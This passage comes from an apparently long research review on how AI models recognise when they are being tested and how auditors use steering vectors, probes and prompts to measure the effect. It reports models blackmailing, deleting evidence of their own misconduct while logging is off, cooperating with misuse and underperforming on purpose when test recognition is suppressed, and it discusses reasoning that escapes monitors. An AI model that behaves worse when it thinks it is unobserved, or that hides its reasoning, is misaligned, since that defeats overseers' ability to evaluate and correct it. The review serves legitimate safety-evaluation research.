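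Other experiments in the study are more informative about the sycophancy hypothesis. Training models on sycophantic answers increased their sensitivity to the style cues, significantly in three of four models, with little increase in misaligned behaviour. The researchers also asked several models whether an interaction was an evaluation. Even when the system prompt said they were deployed, the models answered yes 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the writing style. Asking the question may itself have raised these rates, but the result is a further reason to doubt that a denial in the prompt would work as well on an ordinary model as it did on Donnelly and colleagues' organism.

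### Human and automated graders

A model that recognises a test may also infer who will mark it. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 forum post, describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair stated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would. The researchers injected the vector at one layer to steer the model towards either the automated or the human grader.

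Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to kill someone or leak secrets in simulated company scenarios, and more power-seeking and violent in text adventures. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In some wrong answers, the model's reasoning included the correct answer, but the model chose a popular misconception because the question looked like trivia. Steering towards the human grader mostly had the opposite effects.

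The pattern had exceptions, so the vector doesn't simply separate good behaviour from bad. Steering towards the automated grader reduced deception and manipulation in the text adventures, and slightly reduced blackmail in another company scenario. It had no clear effect on refusals. Steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy, and increased cheating on one set of impossible coding tasks.

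A commenter pointed out that the prompts varied two things at once. The script checked whether an answer was *correct*, while the person rated how *good* it was. To separate these, the commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations of a machine (M) or human (H) grader with a correctness (C) or quality (Q) criterion, and computed two directions:

$$v_{\text{grader}} = \tfrac12\big[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\big]$$

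$$v_{\text{criterion}} = \tfrac12\big[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\big]$$

The grader and criterion directions sum to $MC - HQ$, the contrast in the original post. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the grader direction and 0.76 to the criterion direction, so the criterion contributed at least as much to it as the grader did.

The commenter then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, and steered with what was left of each and with a random vector of the same length. The first figure in each cell below is for steering towards the human or quality side, and the second is for steering towards the machine or correctness side.

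| Vector | Killing, strength 0.1 | Killing, strength 0.3 | TruthfulQA, strength 0.1 | TruthfulQA, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 14% / 84% | 87.0% / 82.3% | 88.1% / 79.6% |
| Grader only | 72% / 72% | 32% / 74% | 87.0% / 83.8% | 87.6% / 83.2% |
| Criterion only | 56% / 78% | 22% / 92% | 84.8% / 84.2% | 86.3% / 82.5% |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 54% / 36% | 84.1% / 85.1% | 85.3% / 85.7% |

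At the lower strength, the rate of killing changed with the criterion and not at all with the grader. The commenter concludes that harmful actions depend on the criterion, while truthfulness, personality and the gaming of scoring rules depend on the grader. The conclusion about truthfulness holds only at the lower strength, since the two vectors had nearly equal effects at 0.3.

In the company scenarios, the rate of leaking secrets was 94% when steering with the random vector in one direction at strength 0.3, and 48% in the other direction. A large effect in these scenarios therefore isn't good evidence that a vector's meaning matters. The random vector barely changed the TruthfulQA results, so the smaller effects of the other vectors there are easier to trust.

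The researchers then made a new vector by comparing prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering towards the human grader again reduced misconduct in the company scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase misconduct. They infer that the earlier increase in misconduct came from the automated grader, not from the loss of a human one.

The vector probably does not represent test recognition. Its similarity to a contrast between a benchmark and the real world was only 0.27, and its similarity to the mere mention of grading was zero. One of the researchers suspects that training gave the model different habits in different contexts, and that the model does not reason about the grader. Another commenter suggests that the model treats the scenario as a game because grading by a script implies that nothing real is at stake. Prompts that promise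 automated grading but also say the answer will affect real people would help distinguish these explanations.

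## Steering away from test recognition in developers' pre-release audits

Developers test a model before releasing it and publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used steering to estimate how much better those results look because the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic steers the model away from this recognition during tests and measures whether the model behaves worse.

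Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why the company tried steering the model away from recognising tests. During training, the model had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic's models rarely do anything harmful when they make such remarks. Discarding the transcripts with these remarks and counting harmful actions in the rest works only if the model mentions every test it recognises.

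### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Ten of the vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that four features had grown stronger on prompts from misalignment tests. These were for fake text, fictional text, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For one set of tests, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about testing can't explain the increase there. They used these four features and six others with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream".

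The other four vectors came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI talking with a user. The vector is the difference between the activations at the last token of each prompt. The remaining three pairs contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, a hypothetical situation with the current one, and a statement about testing with no statement.

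The researchers steered against each vector at every token and used ten randomly chosen features as controls. The main tests were 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when the system isn't logging deletions.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered |
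|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, all 14 vectors made the remarks less common, but only some led to harmful actions. The control features reduced the remarks less and caused no harmful actions. This is decent evidence that a strong disturbance isn't enough to make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. With 100 prompts, though, a rate of 1% is a single response, so only the largest effects are clearly more than noise.

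The four vectors from prompt pairs also had no controls of matching length. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the ten chosen features, but it only multiplied the four vectors by a common factor, so some may have worked better than others simply because they were longer. Anthropic chose the steering strengths informally, looking for the largest effect that didn't garble the text, and acknowledges that the field needs a more systematic method.

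### Why the vectors gave mixed results

Anthropic offers two explanations for the differences between vectors. Test recognition may have several parts, some affecting whether the model mentions a test and others affecting whether it behaves differently during one. Alternatively, some vectors may also represent something else, such as "act ethically". Steering against such a vector will make the model behave less ethically even if recognising tests has no effect on its conduct. Anthropic considers the second explanation less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

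One transcript shows how hard it is to choose between such explanations. In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against the vector for testing versus conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the unsteered model had recognised the test without mentioning it. However, the steered model didn't reason about whether it should delete the files, as the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves, so Anthropic also considers it possible that steering just made the model reason worse.

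The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 automated audits, in which another model plays the users and runs the scenario over many turns. The vectors for fake content and for fictional versus real scenarios each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than the random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on private data marked as off limits and wrote that this violated the policy, so the steering evidently hadn't worked by making it forget the rule.

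Anthropic concludes that test recognition accounts for some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even with the most harmful vector, the model misbehaved in fewer of the invented scenarios than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%). The difference was much larger on research sabotage, at a few percent compared with over 40%. Because Sonnet 4 was not steered, its true rate is higher than measured if it also behaves better when it recognises a test, as Anthropic expects of its other models. Sonnet 4.5's advantage would then be larger. But the steering may have removed only some of Sonnet 4.5's test recognition, in which case the comparison makes Sonnet 4.5 look better than it is.

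A version of Sonnet 4.5 from before the end of training was easier to steer. Nearly every vector eliminated its remarks about tests, and some raised its rate of harmful actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that the later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Alternatively, the final model may recognise tests more robustly, so that the same amount of steering removes less of that recognition.

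The researchers also checked whether the features vary with the model's behaviour without steering. They used the combined strength of the four features to predict behaviour in 1,000 responses from the earlier version. This measure distinguished modestly between responses with and without a remark about testing. Among responses without a remark, it predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, and did even less well when the researchers read the features from the prompt alone. The features therefore explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour, even though steering against them can change behaviour.

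### A model that recognises more tests and mentions fewer

Anthropic used the same general approach for Claude Opus 4.5 and then for Claude Opus 4.6, whose results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The case for internal evidence was stronger for Opus 4.6 because the two usual behavioural measures had moved in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model, and compared it with two older ones:

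| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a single interaction as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates how much better Opus 4.6 is at telling tests from real use. A model can identify more tests by answering "test" more readily, but it will then mislabel more real interactions. Choosing from a pair avoids this problem, and there Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by only eight points. For a rough estimate, assume that the evidence each model gets from tests and from real interactions follows two bell curves of equal width. The results on pairs then imply that Opus 4.6 would have identified about 22% of single tests if it had been as reluctant to answer "test" as Opus 4.5 was. Most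 of the rise would therefore come from its greater readiness to answer "test".

The model's ability to recognize tests had improved even as its spontaneous remarks about being tested fell by four-fifths. Steering acts on the model's activations during the test, and the evaluator then observes what the model does. This doesn't require the model to remark on the test or answer questions about it.

How often a model remarks that it is being tested also depends on the tests. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, saw high levels of stated test awareness in its preliminary work on Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but decided that its tests would provide little evidence either way without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. A participant in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, guessed that Apollo didn't have access to the model's internals,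 which it would have needed for steering. Outside evaluators can use steering only on open-weight models or with the developer's cooperation.

### Changes to the method for Claude Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the autoencoder features and used only vectors from contrasting prompts. It kept the pairs for testing versus conversation and for fiction versus reality, and added two vectors built from the prompts that Hua and colleagues wrote for their model organism.

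Anthropic built the new, much better controls from pairs of sentences that had a similar structure but were unrelated to test recognition, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These controls went through the same procedure as the real vectors, so they also tested whether the procedure had side effects.

Anthropic also rescaled the vectors to a standard size, which removes most of the earlier problem with length. It set the strength at 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. This was roughly the highest strength that rarely produced odd text. The method adds a vector at every layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the vectors at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, ten layers of steering add up to about the length of an average activation.

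In the automated audits, steering with the vector for testing versus conversation reduced the model's remarks about tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most, while power-seeking and deception of users increased less. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

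The remaining tests showed almost no change:

- **Blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.** The rates stayed near zero with every vector, although some vectors greatly reduced the remarks about tests.
- **Deceiving users on instruction, and sycophancy.** Both stayed near zero, with no meaningful difference between the real vectors and the controls.
- **Biology questions.** Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous topics. Steering against test recognition, or against refusal, had no significant effect on its accuracy.

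The most harmful vector differed between the two models' audits. The fiction-versus-reality vector was one of the strongest in Sonnet 4.5 but did little in Opus 4.6. An auditor can't tell in advance which pair of prompts will work, so it makes sense to try several and look at the worst result. That result may understate how harmfully the model would behave if it didn't recognise tests, because every vector may have left some recognition in place, or overstate it, because picking the worst of several favours vectors that happen to have harmful side effects.

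Anthropic used contrasting prompts again in its audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### The bookshelf vector

Comparisons with unrelated vectors are informative only if those vectors are usually harmless. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team cast doubt on that assumption in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. The team applied Anthropic's method to GLM-5. It had reported in an earlier post that this model behaves differently in some alignment tests because it recognises them as tests.

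The details here come from *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary of the post. The summary makes at least one error, crediting Anthropic with evaluation prompts that Anthropic had borrowed from Hua and colleagues.

The team used a scenario in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and steered at all layers at once. It also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to check that steering wasn't ruining its general abilities. One control was a vector from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. According to Smith, this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts did. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often remarked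 that the scenario was a test.

A vector that only damaged the model would probably not have opposite effects when added and subtracted. The bookshelf vector must overlap with something that matters in this scenario, perhaps including test recognition. Anthropic had argued that its vectors were unlikely to contain anything about good behaviour because the prompts didn't mention it. The bookshelf sentences don't mention it either, so that argument looks weak.

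Rescaling might explain part of the result, if the team rescaled its vectors as Anthropic did. Two sentences that differ only in "top" and "bottom" probably produce similar activations, so the vector between them is short, and stretching it to a standard length also stretches anything incidental in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluation vector has length 5 with an incidental part of length 1, and the bookshelf vector has length 1 with an incidental part of length 0.5. After both are stretched to length 10, the incidental parts have lengths 2 and 5. The comparison would be fairer if the vectors were matched by how much they change the model's predictions, as in *SteerCheck*.

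When steering GLM-5, a stronger injection also didn't always have a larger effect in the same direction. A single vector could make remarks about tests rarer and also make blackmail rarer in the responses without such remarks. Such vectors make reassuring results harder to trust, because they might hide an increase in misconduct that would have occurred if the vector had affected only test recognition.

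According to Smith, the team thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal real changes of behaviour in response to tests, but that more work is needed to be confident in the results and that safety claims based on steering need caution. That seems fair, because Anthropic's controls had much less effect than its best vectors in both models. The institute tested a different model, and an unrelated vector that has a strong effect in GLM-5 may have none in Claude.

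The reliability of these audits depends partly on the number of controls, and Anthropic used "several" for Opus 4.6. If one unrelated pair of sentences in ten has a large effect, an auditor who tries three pairs has a 73% chance of missing all such effects. With few controls, an evaluation vector can also stand out by chance. If evaluation vectors had no more effect than unrelated ones and an auditor tested four of each, the vector with the largest effect would be an evaluation vector half the time. In Opus 4.6, only one of the four evaluation vectors stood out. The confidence intervals in the card don't settle whether this was luck, because they don't measure how much the result would vary with other pairs of sentences. Luck is a less likely explanation for Sonnet 4.5's result, since several of its vectors caused harmful actions and none of the ten random features did.

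The team also tried vectors that change the purpose the model attributes to the test, such as measuring safety or capability, rather than whether it recognizes the situation as a test. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well. This fits the finding in *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* that a model's behavior can depend on who it expects to grade it and by what criterion.

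Besides Anthropic's models, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to a brief announcement by Bloom that doesn't mention steering.

### From a steered change to unobserved behaviour

An auditor who sees a steered model behave worse would like to conclude that the model behaves worse when nobody is watching. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The vector made the model less likely to recognise the test, and not just less likely to mention it.
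2. The model behaved worse *because* it no longer recognised the test.
3. In real use, the model is in a similar state to the steered model.
4. A model in real use takes itself to be unobserved.

A drop in a model's written remarks about being tested is weak evidence that it recognises tests less often, so Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, which wrote free-form descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail scenario and asked another model whether any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the unsteered model recognised the test in a very high share of responses. Steering lowered the share substantially, but it remained fairly high even though the written remarks had almost disappeared.

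This supports the view that steering affects more than the remarks, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret because a response counted as showing recognition if just one of its 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly mentions an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and the errors are independent, 64% of responses will count even if there is no recognition. The blackmail scenario is also rather contrived, so the oracle might describe a test because the text resembles one. Running the same check on ordinary conversations would show how many detections are false alarms.

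The bookshelf vector matters most here because it shows that steering can increase misconduct for reasons unrelated to the vector's intended meaning. The more common such side effects are, the less an auditor can infer from an increase. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real, and that steering would reveal this 80% of the time. If side effects make the model look worse in only 10% of the remaining cases, a bad result raises the chance to 67%. If they do so in half of those cases, it raises the chance to only 29%.

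A vector that accurately represents tests may not control the model's behaviour. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a forum post about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, describes a direction built from data that controlled for prompt format. The direction distinguished test framing from deployment framing with an AUC of about 0.81 but, as the title indicates, didn't detect the model's deliberate underperformance.

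Auditors also can't assume which way steering will shift the results. Two of the three models that Abdelnabi and Salem edited complied less with harmful requests when they were less aware of being tested, so steering away from test recognition would make such a model look safer.

Even if the vector works exactly as intended, the steered model may be a poor guide to deployment, because suspicion might be useful there too. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. A request for help with a crime looks suspicious whether it comes from an evaluator or a criminal, and the model might react to both similarly. Steering would then remove a safeguard that the deployed model has, and the results would exaggerate the risk. This explanation fits the results fairly well, since the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse. Developers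 could investigate it by checking whether the model's representation of testing is also active when real users make harmful requests.

Steering also does not make the test scenario more realistic. A model's behaviour in a contrived blackmail story may be weak evidence of how it would behave during a long coding job inside a company. More realistic tests address this problem. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, published in September 2026, Anthropic has been building scenarios from real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure.

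The vectors contrast tests with conversations, or fiction with reality, and none of the prompts includes a statement that nobody is watching. A model in real use might well represent that its developer monitors it, that the user reads every answer, or that the company it works for keeps logs. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to notice misconduct could therefore pass a steered audit and still misbehave when it finds a gap in the monitoring. To study this, an auditor would need a separate contrast between monitored and unmonitored situations, both presented as real. The present experiments could at most support a claim about how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

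Conversely, auditors may want to conclude that a model is safe in real use because steering didn't change its behaviour. Side effects that increase misconduct are less of a problem here, since they would make a safe model look dangerous. The main problem is that the vector may not have removed the model's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic's oracle results for Opus 4.6 come from the same blackmail scenario in which steering had almost no effect on behaviour, so the near-zero blackmail rate may partly reflect remaining test recognition. Small samples add to the uncertainty, since no harmful actions in 100 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a deployed model may face similar situations far more than 100 times.

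According to Business Standard, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect.

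## How steering and probing compare with prompting and other audit tools

An auditor can use the prompt to instruct a model to behave as it would in deployment. To find out what the model is doing, the auditor can question it or read its output. Neither approach requires access to activations or a search for the right layer and steering strength. Steering and probing are worth the extra work only where they do better than these simpler methods, or where auditors can't trust the simpler methods.

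### Putting a concept into an answer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For every concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that expressed it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. Most of the activation methods learned a vector from these examples. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

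A judge model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it addressed the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer that ignores the concept scores 0, however fluent it is. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five requests and scored it on five others, which avoids the selection bias that affects many steering studies.

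They also tested how well each method distinguished texts that expressed a concept from texts that didn't. For prompting, they asked a judge model to read the text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
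| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Classifier that counts words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, scoring about four times as high as a difference of averages. The latter's score is what a method would get if 12% of its answers were perfect and the rest scored zero. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for the difference of averages hardly changed.

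The benchmark suits prompting because a model will normally follow an instruction to mention a bridge. An instruction about testing, however, can make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test. Even so, in Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, telling the model directly that it was not being tested had a far larger effect than a steering vector.

The linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst steering methods, so good performance at one task is weak evidence of good performance at the other. When the researchers picked the sparse-autoencoder features that were best at detection, steering got slightly worse.

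### Detecting a concept

Vectors have only a tiny advantage in detection overall, but it grows when the concept is rare, as it would be in monitoring. When about 1% of texts contained the concept, the difference-of-averages vector had an F1 score of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.44 to 0.50 for the judge model. The judge could give only three ratings, which may have ruled out a strict enough threshold. Running a vector on every text also takes much less compute than running a second language model.

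The task was fairly easy, however. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of the concepts must have been recognisable from vocabulary. One model also wrote all the positive training examples and another wrote all the negative ones, so a detector could gain something by learning to recognise which model wrote an example. The test set partly guarded against this by including extra negatives, written by GPT-4o mini, that used related words in a different sense.

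More importantly, the labels record what a text is about, not what the model believes, so the high AUCs here do not contradict the near-chance results on hidden test recognition.

### Benchmarks since AxBench

Steering now beats prompting in some tests. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. The method scored higher than prompting in both AxBench settings tested, one in each of two Gemma models. Its answers expressed the concept more strongly, which raised its score, but in the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. Models also followed instructions more often with steering and a prompt together than with the prompt alone, though some became less coherent.

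This improves steering, but it probably helps auditors less than other users. A method that reproduces the effects of prompts presumably needs prompts that work, but auditors use steering because the model might not treat the prompt as true.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines too. It chooses the best of 20 steering strengths for each feature, while prompting has no strength to tune. This favours steering if the paper uses the same requests to choose the strength and to score it.

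Other researchers question what AxBench measures. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained, because they come from sparse-autoencoder features, and that its requests weren't designed to test them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for only two side effects, loss of fluency and loss of instruction-following. A vector could therefore score well on AxBench and still cause many of the changes in other behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured.

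A well-trained vector can now match or beat a prompt at making a small model express a concept. The plain difference of averages, which developers use in most of their audits, has not been shown to do this.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. To study this, researchers train a behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such exercises from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, although researchers had trained it to conceal this.

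The other exercise concerned deliberate underperformance. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of december 2025*, a red team built five models, some that underperformed under certain conditions and others that were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, meaning prompts and outputs only, wasn't enough to identify the underperforming models. Tools that read a model's internals could help here, because a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks it.

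Human investigators can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

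The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
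| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a second model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results. None of these tools needs the audited model's activations.

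The tools included two forms of steering. One used an honesty vector made from pairs of honest and dishonest answers. The other used a vector made by contrasting openings that tend to elicit confessions with ordinary openings. For each question, the agent saw both the normal answer and the steered one. The other tools that used activations were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle.

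On average, these five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel. Without the honesty vector, the other four tools averaged about three points better than chat alone.

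The confession vector and the activation oracle did best, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. A tool with no effect would do so on about seven by chance, so this is weak evidence that they help in general.

The leading black-box tool, which has the model continue raw text, also works less well on models that did not learn the behaviour from documents. It found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, probably because those models could reproduce something like the documents. Its overall score implies a success rate of only about 31% on the other models. A model that had acquired a bad habit in ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

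### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produce relevant evidence on their own often don't help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. On a model that faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding.

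Honesty steering made the audits worse, because steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads instead of continuing a search that might have worked. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far from the best available in late 2026, so a better investigator might avoid some of these mistakes. But even a more capable agent would need some way to tell a true confession from one the vector produced.

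Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of regulation when a user discussed specific AI legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. However, the researchers had used this model while developing the tools, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, but the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's next message. These simulated users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

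AuditBench is poor evidence about steering against test recognition, because an honesty vector is meant to help an investigator find an unknown behaviour, while a test-recognition vector is meant to make the results of existing tests more representative. The false confessions are still relevant to both, because they are another case of steering making a model look worse than it is.

### Varying a concept inside a decision

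In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) test whether changing a model's internal representation of a concept changes a decision that the concept shouldn't affect. This is a more modest aim than finding out what the model believes.

In one task, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The usual test for bias changes the stated gender in the application and compares the results. Cyberey and colleagues instead left the gender unstated and built a gender vector $v$ from unrelated sentences. They removed whatever component $\rho$ the activation already had in that direction, then added a chosen amount:

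$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The slope of a line fitted to the model's answers measures how strongly the decision depends on the concept.

As a check, they put first names into the applications instead of stating a gender. The table shows the effect on the probability of a "bad" rating, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model favoured women.

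| Model | Stated gender | Gender vector | Second gender vector | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender had almost no effect, so an ordinary audit would probably have passed the model. The vector suggested a much larger bias, and tests with names then confirmed that real inputs could produce one. For Fin-Llama3-8B, which has extra training on financial text, changing the stated gender showed a bias in the wrong direction by this standard.

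The effect sizes in the table are hard to compare because the vector columns give the change for one unit of $\lambda$, which depends on how the researchers scaled the vector, while the other columns give the difference between two groups of applicants. The effect of names in Llama-3.1-8B shrinks from −4.3 to −1.3 when the set includes slightly less gendered names. Such a sharp drop suggests that the most gendered names might differ in other ways, such as ethnicity or rarity.

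Steering barely affected how much the decisions depended on other variables, such as credit history. The share of variation explained by each of the main variables changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers inserted names. This is good evidence that the vector didn't disrupt the task, although an unrelated vector might have shifted the decisions by as much. In two further tasks, on university admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so the vectors don't indicate bias everywhere.

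Results from a simulated trial are less convincing. The only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream English. In Saul-7B, a legal model, switching the dialect raised convictions by 2.9 points, while the race vector raised them by 19.7. A second race vector, from different data and a different layer, raised them by only 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues see this as a sign that input tests are inconsistent. The models might also be compensating when the prompt mentions race, in which case the vector wouldn't predict their decisions about those defendants.

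The credit results suggest that an auditor can use a vector to find a possible dependence with little effort, then look for ordinary inputs that produce it. The final evidence is a change in the model's decisions on realistic text, so this evidence doesn't depend on what the vector means.

### As visible reasoning becomes less informative

The comparisons so far assume that an auditor can learn a lot from what a model writes, but that assumption is getting weaker. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without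 visible reasoning, and concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter medium-length reasoning in only 1.7% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* in Financial Express. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks included no written reasoning. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives.

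Prompts have a related weakness because the model can read them and respond as if they were false. Baek and colleagues found that models' outputs often described the situation as an evaluation even when the system prompt described it as deployment. Steering with a vector adds no text that the model could discount in this way. This is the best argument for steering in audits, and it holds even if vectors don't beat prompts on a benchmark where models treat prompts as genuine.

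But activation methods may not be ready to replace written reasoning. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts. In a summary of that report, Taylor describes methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop but too immature to compensate for losses elsewhere. Some products already use simple probes, while the more advanced techniques remain experimental. Taylor also recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, because such changes could make it harder to build effective tools for the model afterwards. The same advances that make written reasoning less useful could therefore affect vectors too.

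### Access, tuning and false reassurance

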